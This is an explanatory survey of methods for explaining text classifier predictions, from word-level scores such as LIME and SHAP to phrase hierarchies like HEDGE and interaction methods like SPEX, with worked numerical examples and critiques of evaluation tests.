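# Explanations of text classifiers beyond word-by-word importance scores

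## Word scores for text classifiers and what they leave out

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text or a pair of texts. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, forums use them to flag hateful comments, and fact-checking systems use them to label a claim as supported or refuted by a document. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters. Such a network returns a label and a probability, but does not show which parts of the text mattered.

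Word scores, also called token-level attributions, are the usual way to explain a text classifier's prediction. Each score measures how much one word (or token, a word piece) contributed to the prediction. Interfaces tend to show the scores as colours, one for words that pushed towards the label and another for words that pushed against it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods into families. Some use the network's gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes) or its attention weights. Others need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and mask (delete or blank) parts of the text to see how the output changes.

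### Three ways to score a word

The simplest method is leave-one-out masking. Delete one word, run the classifier again, and record how far the probability of the predicted label falls:

score(word) = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the word)

Removing each word in turn from a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier, including one on the full text. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied a version of this method to film reviews, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive line.

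*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many versions of a text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, counting versions closer to the original more heavily. The formula uses a limited number of words, and each word's weight in it is that word's score. The scores describe the classifier only near the original text, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even there.

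Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are words. A word's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution, meaning the change in the classifier's score when that word is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to an empty text. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built the method SHAP on this idea and showed that, within a class of additive explanations, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. One such property is that the word scores, plus the classifier's score for the empty text, add up to its score for the full text. Exact values take a lot of computation because a text of 30 tokens has over a billion subsets, so practical tools sample a few thousand of them.

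### Two negative words with positive scores

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what word scores miss. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that a sentiment classifier scores praise above zero and criticism below zero, and that we mask only "never" and "fails".

| Words kept, of "never" and "fails" | Positive score (invented) |
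|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| only "never" | −1.0 |
| only "fails" | −1.2 |
| both | +1.5 |

Each word alone makes the sentence more negative, but together they make it clearly positive. The Shapley value of "never" is the average change in score from adding it before and after "fails". Adding it first moves the score from 0 to −1.0, and adding it after "fails" moves the score from −1.2 to +1.5. These changes are −1.0 and +2.7, so the average is +0.85. For "fails", the changes are −1.2 and +2.5, and the average is +0.65. An interface would colour both words as positive, and Kang and colleagues report that methods of this kind give both words positive scores.

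The arithmetic contains no mistake. The two values sum to 1.5, as they should. What has gone missing is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, compute it from a difference with four terms:

interaction = score(both) − score(only the first) − score(only the second) + score(neither)

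Here the difference is 1.5 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0 = 3.7, larger than any score in the table. A result of zero would mean that the two effects simply add. In a longer text, Chen and colleagues average this difference over many choices of which other words to keep, because how two words combine depends on what surrounds them.

The odd word scores also come from the interaction of 3.7. The Shapley method splits it evenly, so "never" receives −1.0 + 1.85 = +0.85 and "fails" receives −1.2 + 1.85 = +0.65. Leave-one-out masking gives the whole interaction to each word, for scores of +2.7 and +2.5, which together far exceed the sentence's score. A LIME-style linear fit with equal weight on the four versions produces the same word scores as the Shapley method and misses every score in the table by 0.925, a quarter of the interaction.

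Worse, a reader cannot tell from the Shapley values how the classifier combined the words. A second classifier might score "never" alone at +0.85, "fails" alone at +0.65 and the pair at +1.5. It treats both words as mild praise and just adds their scores, yet its Shapley values are identical to those of the first classifier, so the two produce the same coloured sentence despite behaving very differently.

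In ordinary reviews, the label often depends on how the rest of the sentence changes a word's meaning. The words that misled Li and colleagues' network included sentiment words in concessions ("an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort"), in irony, and after verbs like "should" ("i should be enjoying this").

### Scores that change when they should not

Even exact, repeatable word scores would leave out the effects of word combinations, and the scores are often not repeatable. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey of LIME variants, lists small changes in the input, random sampling, repeated runs, and the underlying model as the causes. Someone who notices that an explanation has changed cannot tell which of these is responsible.

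*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) proposed two randomization tests for word-score explanations. The different-initializations test trains two classifiers that differ only in their random starting parameters and compares their explanations of the same text. If the classifiers make the same predictions, the important words should largely agree. The untrained-model test compares a trained classifier with a copy in which random weights replace most of the later training. If an explanation looks the same for both, it cannot depend much on what the model learned.

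In a follow-up paper, *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations are more stable when they score sentences instead of words. They explained classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa (two widely used pretrained language models) and on smaller versions of both. The texts were IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles written in a promotional or neutral tone. For each text, they took the top quarter of words, or of sentences, by SHAP score, and measured the overlap between two such sets as the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union.

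With BERT on film reviews, the two equivalent classifiers had identical top sentences in 53% of cases but never had identical top words. Between the trained and untrained models, the top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for words. Across all twelve pairings of model and dataset, sentences did better than words in eight on the equivalent-classifier test and in ten on the untrained-model test. Words were more consistent between equivalent classifiers in all four Wikipedia pairings. When Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, replaced SHAP, sentences mostly kept their advantage on the equivalent-classifier test but lost it on the untrained-model test.

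When a text is divided into only a few units, zero overlap with a scrambled model is weak evidence because it often occurs by chance. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two pairs drawn at random have no sentence in common 15 times out of 28. The agreement between equivalent classifiers is harder to attribute to chance, since two random pairs would be identical only once in 28 draws.

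Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests like the different-initializations test assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If equivalent classifiers use different words to reach the same labels, then differing explanations are correct, and the instability comes from training. Running the explanation method repeatedly on one fixed classifier avoids this problem. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and found more overlap between runs for sentences than for words in all twelve pairings, by 12 to 67 points on a scale of 100. The gain came from masking whole sentences, which leaves far fewer subsets to sample. Summing word scores into sentence scores often increased the variation.

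The size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered texts with typos, deletions, reordering and paraphrase, and checked whether the top leave-one-out word changed. It changed in about 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in 12.5% for four larger language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Deletion and shuffling caused most of the changes. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top word only about 3% of the time even for the smaller models, which is reassuring if the concern is users rephrasing a complaint. The gap between the two groups remained when the predicted label stayed the same, but the larger models also differ in architecture, so size alone may not explain it.

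Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per task that differed only in random seed. When one class of sentences always contained the name "John" and the other "James", the models' explanations agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the average correlation between explanations for that class fell to around 0.7. Word scores apply only to words in the text, so they cannot directly represent the absence of "John".

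### From a coloured word to a decision

Even if word scores were stable and complete, a moderator who saw three words marked red in a comment would still have to work out whether to overrule the classifier, rewrite the comment or report a fault. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) argues that many explanation methods show information without specifying who should use it, how, or for what. This is a problem of actionability, the extent to which an explanation leads someone to a concrete decision or intervention they would not otherwise have made. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 14 people in education and medicine and catalogued 60 actions that participants connected with 12 categories of information. Designers can test these connections, but interviews cannot establish that an explanation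 would improve the action.

Word scores can sometimes suggest how to fix a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The obvious remedy was to clean the data and retrain the model. The scores were enough here because the fault was a reliance on particular words and the reader could retrain the model.

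Performance on a task is a stricter test, and Zafar and colleagues found little benefit from highlights there. They asked crowdworkers to label film reviews with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. Both kinds of highlights lowered accuracy, from 87% without them to 84% with sentences and 80% with words. The difference between words and sentences did not meet the study's corrected threshold for significance. On the harder Wikipedia task, accuracy was 62% without highlights, 61% with words and 65% with sentences, and these differences were not statistically significant. People given word highlights took longer on that task, averaging about 3,130 seconds compared with 2,290 without highlights.

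Newer formats give the reader more than a score for each word. A hierarchical explanation splits a text into smaller and smaller phrases and scores each one, while an interaction explanation picks out groups of words that act together. For pairs of texts, linked passages connect part of one text to part of the other. An extracted rationale is a subset of the input offered as enough to justify the prediction. A written explanation is a free-text justification generated by a model. A counterfactual edit is a small change to the input that changes the label, and a concept explanation measures the effect of a property that a person would name, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review.

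### Faithful, plausible, useful

Comparing such different explanations requires some agreement on what makes an explanation good. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing or human-like it looks, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending along with a persuasive account of the model's reasons. A plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case, because the judge will act on reasons the model never used.

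An explanation is useful if it helps someone reach a goal, such as catching the model's errors, but a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the classifier worked.

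Nobody can read a network's reasons directly, so researchers test faithfulness by masking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures for a selected piece of text:

comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the selection)

sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | selection alone)

In an invented example, a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.40 with the selected words removed, and 0.85 for the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are removed, here 0.50. Higher is better, since removing the words the classifier relies on should lower the probability. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words are kept, here 0.05. Lower is better, since those words should be enough to produce nearly the same prediction.

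Word scores only rank words, so someone must decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues avoid a single cut-off with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the drops in probability. Chen and colleagues use the same name for the drop at one chosen percentage, averaged over all test texts, so two AOPC figures are not always comparable. Comparing classifiers can mislead even under one definition. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest values a classifier can reach depend on its inner workings, so a score of 0.4 might be near the maximum for one classifier and mediocre for another.

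### Why masking is an imperfect test

A film review with half its words blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses an extreme case to show why this is a problem. A classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, and each prediction is explained by replacing the word with a blank. Every score then depends on the classifier's output for a blank, which never appeared in training. That output reflects the random seed and the designer's settings, so it is a mistake to read the score as something the model learned from data.

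Hase and colleagues accept that removing the words really does lower this particular model's probability, but they object to what people take the drop to mean. Their objection applies to the word scores as well as the tests, because leave-one-out masking, LIME and SHAP all query the classifier on texts with words removed or masked.

Their remedy is to include randomly masked copies of the texts in training, so that masked inputs become familiar. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. For explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset reported, by as much as 24 points, which suggests that part of the earlier success came from classifiers reacting erratically to unfamiliar input. In the same experiments, a search that tried random subsets of words and kept the best one beat LIME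 on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, using the same amount of computation.

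## Hierarchies of phrases: HEDGE on film reviews

Masking works on phrases as well as on single words. If we hide "never fails" as a unit, the change in the classifier's output includes the effect of the interaction between the two words. But we have to choose which phrases to score, because a 20-word sentence contains 210 spans (unbroken runs of words), far too many to show a reader. A hierarchical explanation shows 39 of them, arranged in a tree with the whole sentence at the top and the single words at the bottom.

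HEDGE, which Chen and colleagues published in 2020, builds such a tree by cutting a text into smaller and smaller pieces. Two earlier methods used the network's internals, one to score a phrase and the other to decide which phrases to show.

### Scoring and merging phrases inside an LSTM

An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common text classifier before BERT, reads one word at a time and keeps a running state, a list of numbers that depends on everything read so far. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition (CD), which splits this state after every word:

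state = β (the chosen phrase alone) + γ (anything that involves other words)

The split is difficult because an LSTM passes sums of phrase and context through nonlinear functions and then multiplies the results. CD first rewrites each nonlinear function as a sum with one contribution per input, averaging over the possible orders of the inputs, much as a Shapley value does. It then expands the products into terms, adding those built only from the phrase to β and those that involve an outside word to γ. After the last word, the classifier's final weights convert β into the phrase's score. β and γ always add up to the true state, but the division between them is an approximation. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that CD cannot compute a word's exact effect on the label.

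In the phrase "used to be my favorite", four earlier methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because the whole phrase is a complaint. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews with human labels for individual phrases as well as whole sentences. They looked for reviews where a phrase taking up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. Integrated Gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative. CD reached 0.74 on a measure of how well the scores separated positive from negative phrases, where 1 is complete separation, compared with 0.61 for a plain gradient method and 0.58 for leave-one-out. This test treats the human labels as correct, so it mostly measures plausibility. If the network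 misclassifies a phrase, a score that faithfully reflects this counts as a mistake.

CD can score any phrase, but the user has to choose which ones. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) automated this choice in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD starts with the CD scores of single words, takes the highest-scoring ones and tries extending each by one adjacent word. It ranks the extensions by how much they raise the score, and continues until it has used every word. In their toy example, "very" and "good" first combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes the phrase negative.

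ACD can show where a prediction goes wrong. One SST sentence contained the phrases "a great ensemble cast" and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The LSTM correctly scored the first as positive and the second as negative, and the error appeared only when the two were combined. Colouring individual words by their scores could not have located this mistake. Singh and colleagues also extended CD to other kinds of network, but each type of layer needs its own rules for separating β from γ.

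### Cutting where the interaction is lowest

HEDGE stands for Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any text classifier. The procedure is:

1. Treat the whole text as one span.
2. For every place where a cut could divide a current span, compute the interaction between the two resulting parts.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
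4. Score each of the two new parts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until only single words remain, which takes n − 1 cuts for n words.

The first cut leaves no other spans to consider, so the interaction is the four-term difference, with a blank text as the "neither" case. Chen and colleagues use the review "a waste of good performance", which a classifier labels negative. The probabilities below are invented. Suppose the classifier gives the negative label a probability of 0.90 for the full text and 0.50 for a blank one.

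| Possible first cut | Left part alone | Right part alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / waste of good performance | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| a waste / of good performance | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| a waste of / good performance | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| a waste of good / performance | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

HEDGE would cut after "a" because that cut loses almost nothing. The two cuts that separate "waste" from "good" have high interactions because "good performance" alone looks like praise, but the full text does not.

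From the second cut onwards, the interaction between two parts can depend on which other spans are present. HEDGE handles this with the Shapley interaction index, a weighted average of the four-term difference over every set S of other spans:

index = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × difference(S)

Here |S| is the number of spans in S, and M is the total number of spans, including the two parts. A padding token masks every span that is neither in S nor one of the two parts. The weights add up to 1 and are split equally among the possible sizes of S.

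With 20 spans, 18 are outside the pair whose interaction is being measured, and they form 262,144 possible sets. Chen and colleagues avoid evaluating most of these sets by assuming that phrases interact mainly with their neighbours. They consider only m neighbouring spans, with m = 2 in their experiments, which leaves four sets: neither neighbour (weight 1/3), either one (1/6 each), or both (1/3).

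Chen and colleagues call the chosen cut the "weakest" interaction, but their formula picks the lowest signed value. Suppose a review calls a film "boring" and "terrible", and either word alone is enough for a confident negative label. Their interaction is then well below zero because the second word adds so little, so HEDGE will separate them before it separates two words that have no effect on each other. An early cut therefore doesn't show that two parts are independent, since they may duplicate each other.

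Each new span then gets a score:

score(span) = P(predicted label | span alone) − P(best rival label | span alone)

In the invented example, "good performance" has a probability of 0.08 for the negative label and 0.92 for the positive one, so its score is −0.84. Unlike a CD score, this score ignores context. "Good" has the same score at the bottom of the tree whether the words next to it are "a waste of" or "a really". Those words affect only the scores of the longer spans that include them, higher in the tree.

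### "Waste of good" and "not a bad"

In the real tree for this review, the key spans appear in this order:

| Cuts made | Spans |
|---|---|
| 0 | a waste of good performance |
| 2 | a / waste of good / performance |
| 3 | a / waste / of good / performance |
| 4 | a / waste / of / good / performance |

"Waste of good" has the highest score in the tree. For the same review, LIME picked out "waste" and CD picked out "waste of". Unlike those two explanations, the tree also shows how the LSTM handled the word "good". By itself, "of good" leaned positive, and adding "waste" turned it negative.

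When Chen and colleagues also tried building the tree from the bottom up, "waste" and "good" merged only at the last step. They explain that errors in estimating interactions are largest at the bottom level because it has the most spans, and that a bad early merge affects every later one.

The trees are more informative when used to compare two classifiers. On one positive SST review, BERT predicted the right label and an LSTM predicted the wrong one. BERT's tree kept "not a bad" together after the first cut, as a positive phrase. The LSTM's tree showed no interaction between "not" and "bad", and "bad" pushed the prediction to negative. The two classifiers' trees differed in the same way on "never fails" in another review.

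The two trees suggest that the LSTM handles negation badly. A developer could easily check this with a few dozen negated sentences, and might be able to fix it by adding more of them to the training data. Chen and colleagues do not go beyond this diagnosis, and a couple of selected examples cannot establish how often such a diagnosis would be right.

### What the masking tests measured

Chen and colleagues trained an LSTM, BERT and a CNN (a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short windows of words) on SST and on IMDB film reviews. They deleted the 20% of words ranked most important and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, which is their version of AOPC. SampleShapley, one of the baselines, estimates Shapley values from 100 random samples.

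| Classifier and dataset | HEDGE | SampleShapley | LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.444 | 0.441 |
| CNN, SST | 0.494 | 0.487 | 0.473 | 0.434 |
| BERT, SST | 0.479 | 0.462 | 0.134 | 0.464 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.783 | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.630 |
| CNN, IMDB | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.691 | 0.598 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.411 | 0.355 | 0.060 | 0.335 |

HEDGE came first in all six rows. It also came first on log-odds, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities instead of their difference. Its lead over the next-best method was mostly small, from 0.007 to 0.056, and leave-one-out beat HEDGE when only a few words were removed.

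But these tests barely evaluate the hierarchy, because Chen and colleagues used only the single words at the bottom of the tree to compare HEDGE with methods that score words. A word's score there is the classifier's confidence when given only that word, so no cut or interaction affects it. The table therefore shows that running a classifier on one word at a time ranks words surprisingly well with little computation. SampleShapley needed 200 times as much computation and did slightly worse.

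LIME's 2020 results on BERT also look wrong. *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) repeats the comparison with its own BERT classifier on SST. With the top 20% of words deleted, HEDGE scored 0.441, close to its 0.479 in 2020, but LIME scored 0.558, compared with 0.134 in 2020. Most likely, the 2020 experiments ran LIME with poor settings on BERT, and HEDGE's large lead there was not real.

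One test, the cohesion score, did examine phrases. Chen and colleagues took the top-scoring span in each text, scattered its words at random through the rest of the sentence 100 times, and averaged the fall in the predicted label's probability, which should be larger if the words matter as a phrase. For the LSTM, HEDGE's spans scored 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD. HEDGE's cutting scored higher than ACD's merging on both datasets, but by about one percentage point of probability or less.

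BERT's cohesion scores were much higher, at 0.124 and 0.103. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT relies more on context, which may well be true. But scattering any five words through a sentence damages its grammar, and they did not test randomly chosen spans to measure how much of the fall came from that damage.

### Nine annotators and one phrase at a time

For the human test, Chen and colleagues recruited nine annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used 100 IMDB reviews. The annotators saw a review and the top word or phrase from each explanation method. For each word or phrase, they guessed whether the classifier had predicted positive or negative, or said they could not tell. The coherence score is the share of guesses that matched the classifier's prediction.

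| Method, explaining the LSTM | Coherence |
|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.82 |
| SampleShapley | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | 0.73 |
| ACD | 0.68 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.56 |

The sample screen shows why a phrase can help people guess a classifier's prediction. For "Not a bad movie at all!", one explanation is "bad movie" and another is "not a bad". If the classifier predicted positive, only the second leads to the right guess.

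However, the annotators saw only the top phrase from each hierarchy, which Chen and colleagues limited to five words because HEDGE and ACD can select very long spans. The experiment therefore compared short phrases with single words, and HEDGE beat LIME by four reviews in a hundred.

The scores are harder to interpret because the annotators saw the review itself. The LSTM classified 87% of IMDB reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged each review's sentiment correctly would match the LSTM about 87% of the time, nearly as often as people who saw HEDGE's phrases did. The annotators also guessed the LSTM's label for the same review that the explanation came from, while a stricter test of simulatability would use new reviews.

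When HEDGE explained other classifiers, coherence fell to 0.84 for the CNN and 0.75 for BERT. BERT was the most accurate of the three (93% in one of the paper's tables and 97% in another), so its predictions should have been the easiest to guess from reading the review alone. The phrases seem to have led people away from the right guess. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A simpler explanation is that a model that depends on context is hard to sum up in five words. If so, the rest of the tree might have helped with BERT, but nobody in this experiment got to use it.

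Singh and colleagues showed hierarchies to only eleven people, all graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. The students compared an LSTM with a damaged copy, in which random changes to a quarter of the weights had lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. They saw explanations of two predictions from each model and had to pick the better model. With ACD's trees, they did better than chance and significantly better than with Integrated Gradients or masking. But they also did better than chance with CD scores for single words, and the difference between CD and ACD was not significant.

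The same students ranked ACD's explanations of film reviews highest for making them trust the model, and the difference was significant. But every prediction in the trust questions was correct, so the ranking doesn't show whether the students would have trusted the model less when it was wrong.

### Words that interact at a distance

ACD and HEDGE group only adjacent words. Ju and colleagues call this the connecting rule and argue that it suits human readers better than it suits BERT, which compares all the words in a text at once. One of their examples comes from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence says that a buffet is "available", and the second says that a place "has a" buffet. The prediction depends on matching "available" with "has a", but a tree of adjacent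 words cannot group them until it has joined nearly everything in between. The same problem arises in film reviews such as "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", where other words separate the important ones, "courage" and "is inspiring".

Their method starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups with the strongest interaction, wherever they are in the text. It can use any scoring method, such as LIME or leave-one-out, and measures interaction by how much each group's score changes when the other group is absent:

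interaction(A, B) = |score(A) − score(A without B)| + |score(B) − score(B without A)|

An earlier version, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), shows how this relates to HEDGE. If the scoring method is leave-one-out, each of the two differences equals the four-term difference with the rest of the text left in place. But the absolute values change the result, because a strong negative interaction now brings two groups together.

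Ju and colleagues tested the method with BERT on SST and MNLI, averaging eight AOPC results on a scale of 100. Plain LIME averaged 62.5 and its hierarchical version 68.5. The hierarchical version of leave-one-out raised its average from 52.5 to 63.6. HEDGE averaged 54.7 and ACD 47.9, so both older hierarchical methods did worse than plain LIME.

In a separate comparison, merging only adjacent groups beat plain word scores, and allowing non-adjacent groups to merge improved the results again on both datasets. This is better evidence for hierarchies than the 2020 tests, because the merged groups determined which words to remove. However, Ju and colleagues warn that AOPC tends to favour methods that erase words, such as leave-one-out.

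Groups of words with gaps in them make the explanation harder to read. They cannot form a neat tree over the sentence, so the display shows only the newly merged group at each level. Ju and colleagues ran no human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people can follow the display. They argued that a reliable evaluation would have to be very large, and published all their explanations online instead.

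### Seconds instead of a minute

HEDGE is also slow. A 200-word review requires 199 cuts and up to 19,900 comparisons of possible cuts. Each comparison needs several runs of the classifier unless the program reuses earlier results. In *PE* (short for Poincaré Explanation), Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 70.3 seconds per Yelp review for HEDGE with BERT. Ju and colleagues' method took 20.4 seconds with LIME and 16.2 with leave-one-out, and PE took 2.2 seconds.

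PE saves time by replacing most of the search with geometry. It projects the classifier's internal representations of words into hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent trees with little distortion. One learned projection places texts near a point that represents their label. A second places words so that the distances between them match those in a grammatical parse of the sentence. PE then adds a leave-one-out score for each word and links the closest words first, using an algorithm like the one for a minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that connects every point). The resulting groups can skip over words in the sentence.

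On Yelp, deleting the 20% of words ranked most important lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.138 when PE ranked them and by 0.084 when HEDGE did. PE also led on film reviews and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained the second projection on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, so part of the tree's shape comes from English grammar rather than from the classifier's decision. In one of their examples, the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", PE grouped "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when grammar had a weight of 0.5. With a weight of zero, "center" dropped out of the group, although the classifier and its prediction were the same. The grammatical version is easier to read, but it may not be faithful to how BERT combined the words.

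Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) present HETSG, which has a similar aim, in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*. They argue that users will abandon explanations that take too long. HETSG first finds an important position in the text and then works out in which direction it interacts, rather than checking every possible interaction. In tests on six datasets and three models, it was faster than every baseline, and Nie and colleagues describe its performance as competitive.

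### Levels without interactions in large language models

HEDGE does not carry over directly to large language models that write text. Its score compares the predicted label with the highest-scoring other label, and a written summary has no fixed list of alternatives. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, address this by converting the output into a number. Their framework, MExGen, masks part of the input, generates a new output and measures how similar it is to the original output. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen can instead measure how likely the original output is given the masked input.

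MExGen also works from large units to small ones. It scores sentences first, then splits only the most interesting ones into phrases or words, and the user can choose which. This limits the number of model runs, which grows in proportion to the number of units. But a grammatical parser determines the units, and MExGen does not search for interactions when it decides where to split. It can help a reader find the sentence and phrase that mattered in a long document, which may be the more practical use of a hierarchy, but it does not explain why those words belong together.

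Other recent methods also take their structure from grammar. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes SyntaxShap, which uses paths in a sentence's parse tree to decide which combinations of words to test. *SCAR* (2025) uses a parse tree to divide up the score that a reward model (a model that rates answers during training) gives to a whole response. It uses Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players already in groups, which require testing far fewer combinations. The scores for each span are used to train the language model, and people don't have to interpret them.

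*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) explains outputs at only one level, the sentence. It trains a separate model to score how well each sentence of a prompt fits each sentence of the response, and can then explain an output without calling the language model again. A user learns which sentences of the prompt had the most influence, but not how the words inside them combined.

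## Interactions in long texts: SPEX and ProxySPEX

A phrase tree shows interactions indirectly, through the places where it splits or merges a text. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) and its successor ProxySPEX search for interactions directly and give each one a score, however far apart the words are. They can handle texts of hundreds of words, where earlier methods fail because there are too many combinations of words to check.

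### Too many groups to list

Each word in a text is either kept or masked, so a text of n words has 2^n possible masks, which is about a million for 20 words and more than 10^30 for 100 words. Any group of words might interact, so there are as many possible interactions as masks. The usual compromise is to consider only groups of up to d words, where d is the order, but the number of groups still grows roughly as n^d. A 20-word sentence has 1,350 groups of up to three words, a 100-word review has 166,750, and a 1,000-word review has about 167 million.

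Faith-Shap, a 2023 extension of Shapley values, runs the classifier on many masked versions of a text and fits a formula with a separate weight for every group of words up to a chosen size. For groups below the maximum size, the Shapley-Taylor index (2020) measures how the words interact when all other words are masked. It divides every larger interaction equally among the maximum-size groups it contains. SHAP-IQ (2023) is a general procedure for estimating indices like these from a sample of masks. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes its estimates as quick to compute but inaccurate, especially for larger groups.

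Kang and colleagues, who developed SPEX, could run Faith-Shap with groups of up to four words only on texts of up to 15 words. The limit was 31 words with groups of three and 63 words with pairs. They put the limit of SHAP-IQ at about 20 features (words or other input units).

### Fourier coefficients for "never fails"

SPEX avoids the list by describing the classifier's behaviour in a different form. Let f(S) be the classifier's score when a text keeps only the words in the set S. The Fourier transform turns these scores into one coefficient, F(T), for every group of words T. In the notation of Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, the formula is:

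F(T) = (1/2^n) × sum over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

|S ∩ T| is the number of the group's words that the mask keeps. Each coefficient is the average of all the scores, after flipping the sign of each score whose mask keeps an odd number of the group's words. In the invented scores for "never fails", f was 0 with both words masked, −1.0 with only "never" kept, −1.2 with only "fails" kept, and +1.5 with both kept.

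| Group T | Calculation | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| empty group | (0 − 1.0 − 1.2 + 1.5) / 4 | −0.175 |
| "never" | (0 + 1.0 − 1.2 − 1.5) / 4 | −0.425 |
| "fails" | (0 − 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.5) / 4 | −0.325 |
| both words | (0 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5) / 4 | 0.925 |

Adding up the coefficients with the same rule for signs gives back the scores. For the full phrase, the two single-word coefficients change sign and the other two do not:

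f(both) = −0.175 + 0.425 + 0.325 + 0.925 = 1.5

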